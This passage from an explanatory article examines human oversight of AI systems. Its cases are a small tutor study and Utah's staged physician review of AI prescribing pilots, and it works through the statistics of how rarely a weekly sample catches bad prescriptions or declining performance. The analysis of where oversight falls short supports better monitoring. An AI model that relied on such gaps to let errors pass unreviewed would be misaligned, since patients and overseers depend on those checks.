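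They had good reason to doubt it, because the team used the feedback to update the assistant only once. The lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before it affected students. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't compensate when overseers' reports don't change what the system does. The picker whose report about aisle 14 has no effect has the same problem.

The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show how common these reactions are. It examined what the work was like and didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found. A more interesting job may keep people attentive for longer, but that hasn't been tested.

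### Three stages in Utah

An organisation can also check everything at first and check less as it learns how well the system works. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health, which lets adults in the state get a first prescription for acne treatment through an app without visiting a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service has three stages of physician review.

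| Stage | Patients | What the physician checks | If she catches a bad prescription |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | The patient never receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Decisions already made, every day | The patient may have to stop the treatment |
| 3 | From then until October 2027 | A weekly sample of decisions already made | The same, but only if it is in the sample |

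The AI system in Utah's pilot can prescribe only approved topical treatments and doesn't cover severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A patient can usually stop using a cream that doesn't suit her, so this is a sensible place to try checking prescriptions after the AI issues them. Checking afterwards would be much riskier with a drug that can do serious harm in one dose.

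The state has also made clear who answers for mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it from limiting its liability for harm through its terms of service. It also says the state isn't endorsing the product. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, so it is unclear whether the system also needs federal approval as a medical device.

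Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. If that rate holds, the physician will disagree with fewer than four of the first 100 prescriptions on average. But her agreement is a weaker check if she sees the recommendation before she decides, because automation bias may lead her to accept it. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser, and his two roles could conflict in the way Sterz and colleagues warn about.

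Utah's earlier pilots, which let AI systems renew existing prescriptions, followed a similar pattern. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot and complained that the state hadn't consulted it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data on how often they agreed with the system, but the state has begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's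 *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

A third company, Legion Health, will have lighter checks only after physicians have reviewed its first 250 renewals in advance and agreed with more than 98 per cent of them, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. That allows at most four disagreements. If physicians disagreed with 3 per cent of the system's decisions in the long run, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of passing. A test like this is much better than relaxing checks after a set number of patients regardless of the results, provided the physicians read each case properly.

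### What a weekly sample can find

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that in pilots of this kind human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Whether that is dangerous depends partly on how many cases the physician samples. Nolla's published plans don't state a number, so suppose that she reviews 20 randomly chosen prescriptions a week and recognises every bad one. If a share *p* of all prescriptions are bad, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

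1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The last column of the table gives the lowest error rate at which a single week's sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including a bad prescription.

| Prescriptions in the sample | Chance of finding one if 1% are bad | Chance of finding one if 5% are bad | Error rate needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 3.0% |
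| 300 | 95% | Nearly 100% | 1.0% |

A physician who reviews 20 prescriptions a week can't rely on one week's sample to reveal a problem unless about one prescription in seven is bad. If 1 per cent are bad, she needs 15 weeks, or 299 cases, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the system writes 500 prescriptions a week, it will have issued about 75 bad ones by then. If she recognises only 60 per cent of the bad prescriptions she reads, she needs 25 weeks to have the same chance of catching one.

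It is harder still to notice that a system is getting worse. Suppose the share of prescriptions the physician would disagree with doubles from 4 to 8 per cent. Her weekly sample of 20 would still contain none of them about one week in five.

Checking a small sample also protects few patients. If five of the week's 500 prescriptions are bad, a careful physician who reads 20 and catches 80 per cent of the bad ones she sees will stop 0.16 a week on average. If she skimmed all 500 and caught errors at the average rate of Anthropic's testers, she would stop 0.68. The sample is useful mainly for estimating how often the system goes wrong, so somebody has to decide in advance what result would bring back full review.

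Nolla could learn more from the same 20 cases. The physician could take ten at random to estimate the error rate and choose the other ten from borderline cases, where mistakes are more likely. She could decide on a treatment for each patient before she looks at the AI's choice. The company could return to stage one whenever it makes a major change to the underlying model, because the earlier reviews are weak evidence of how a different model will behave.
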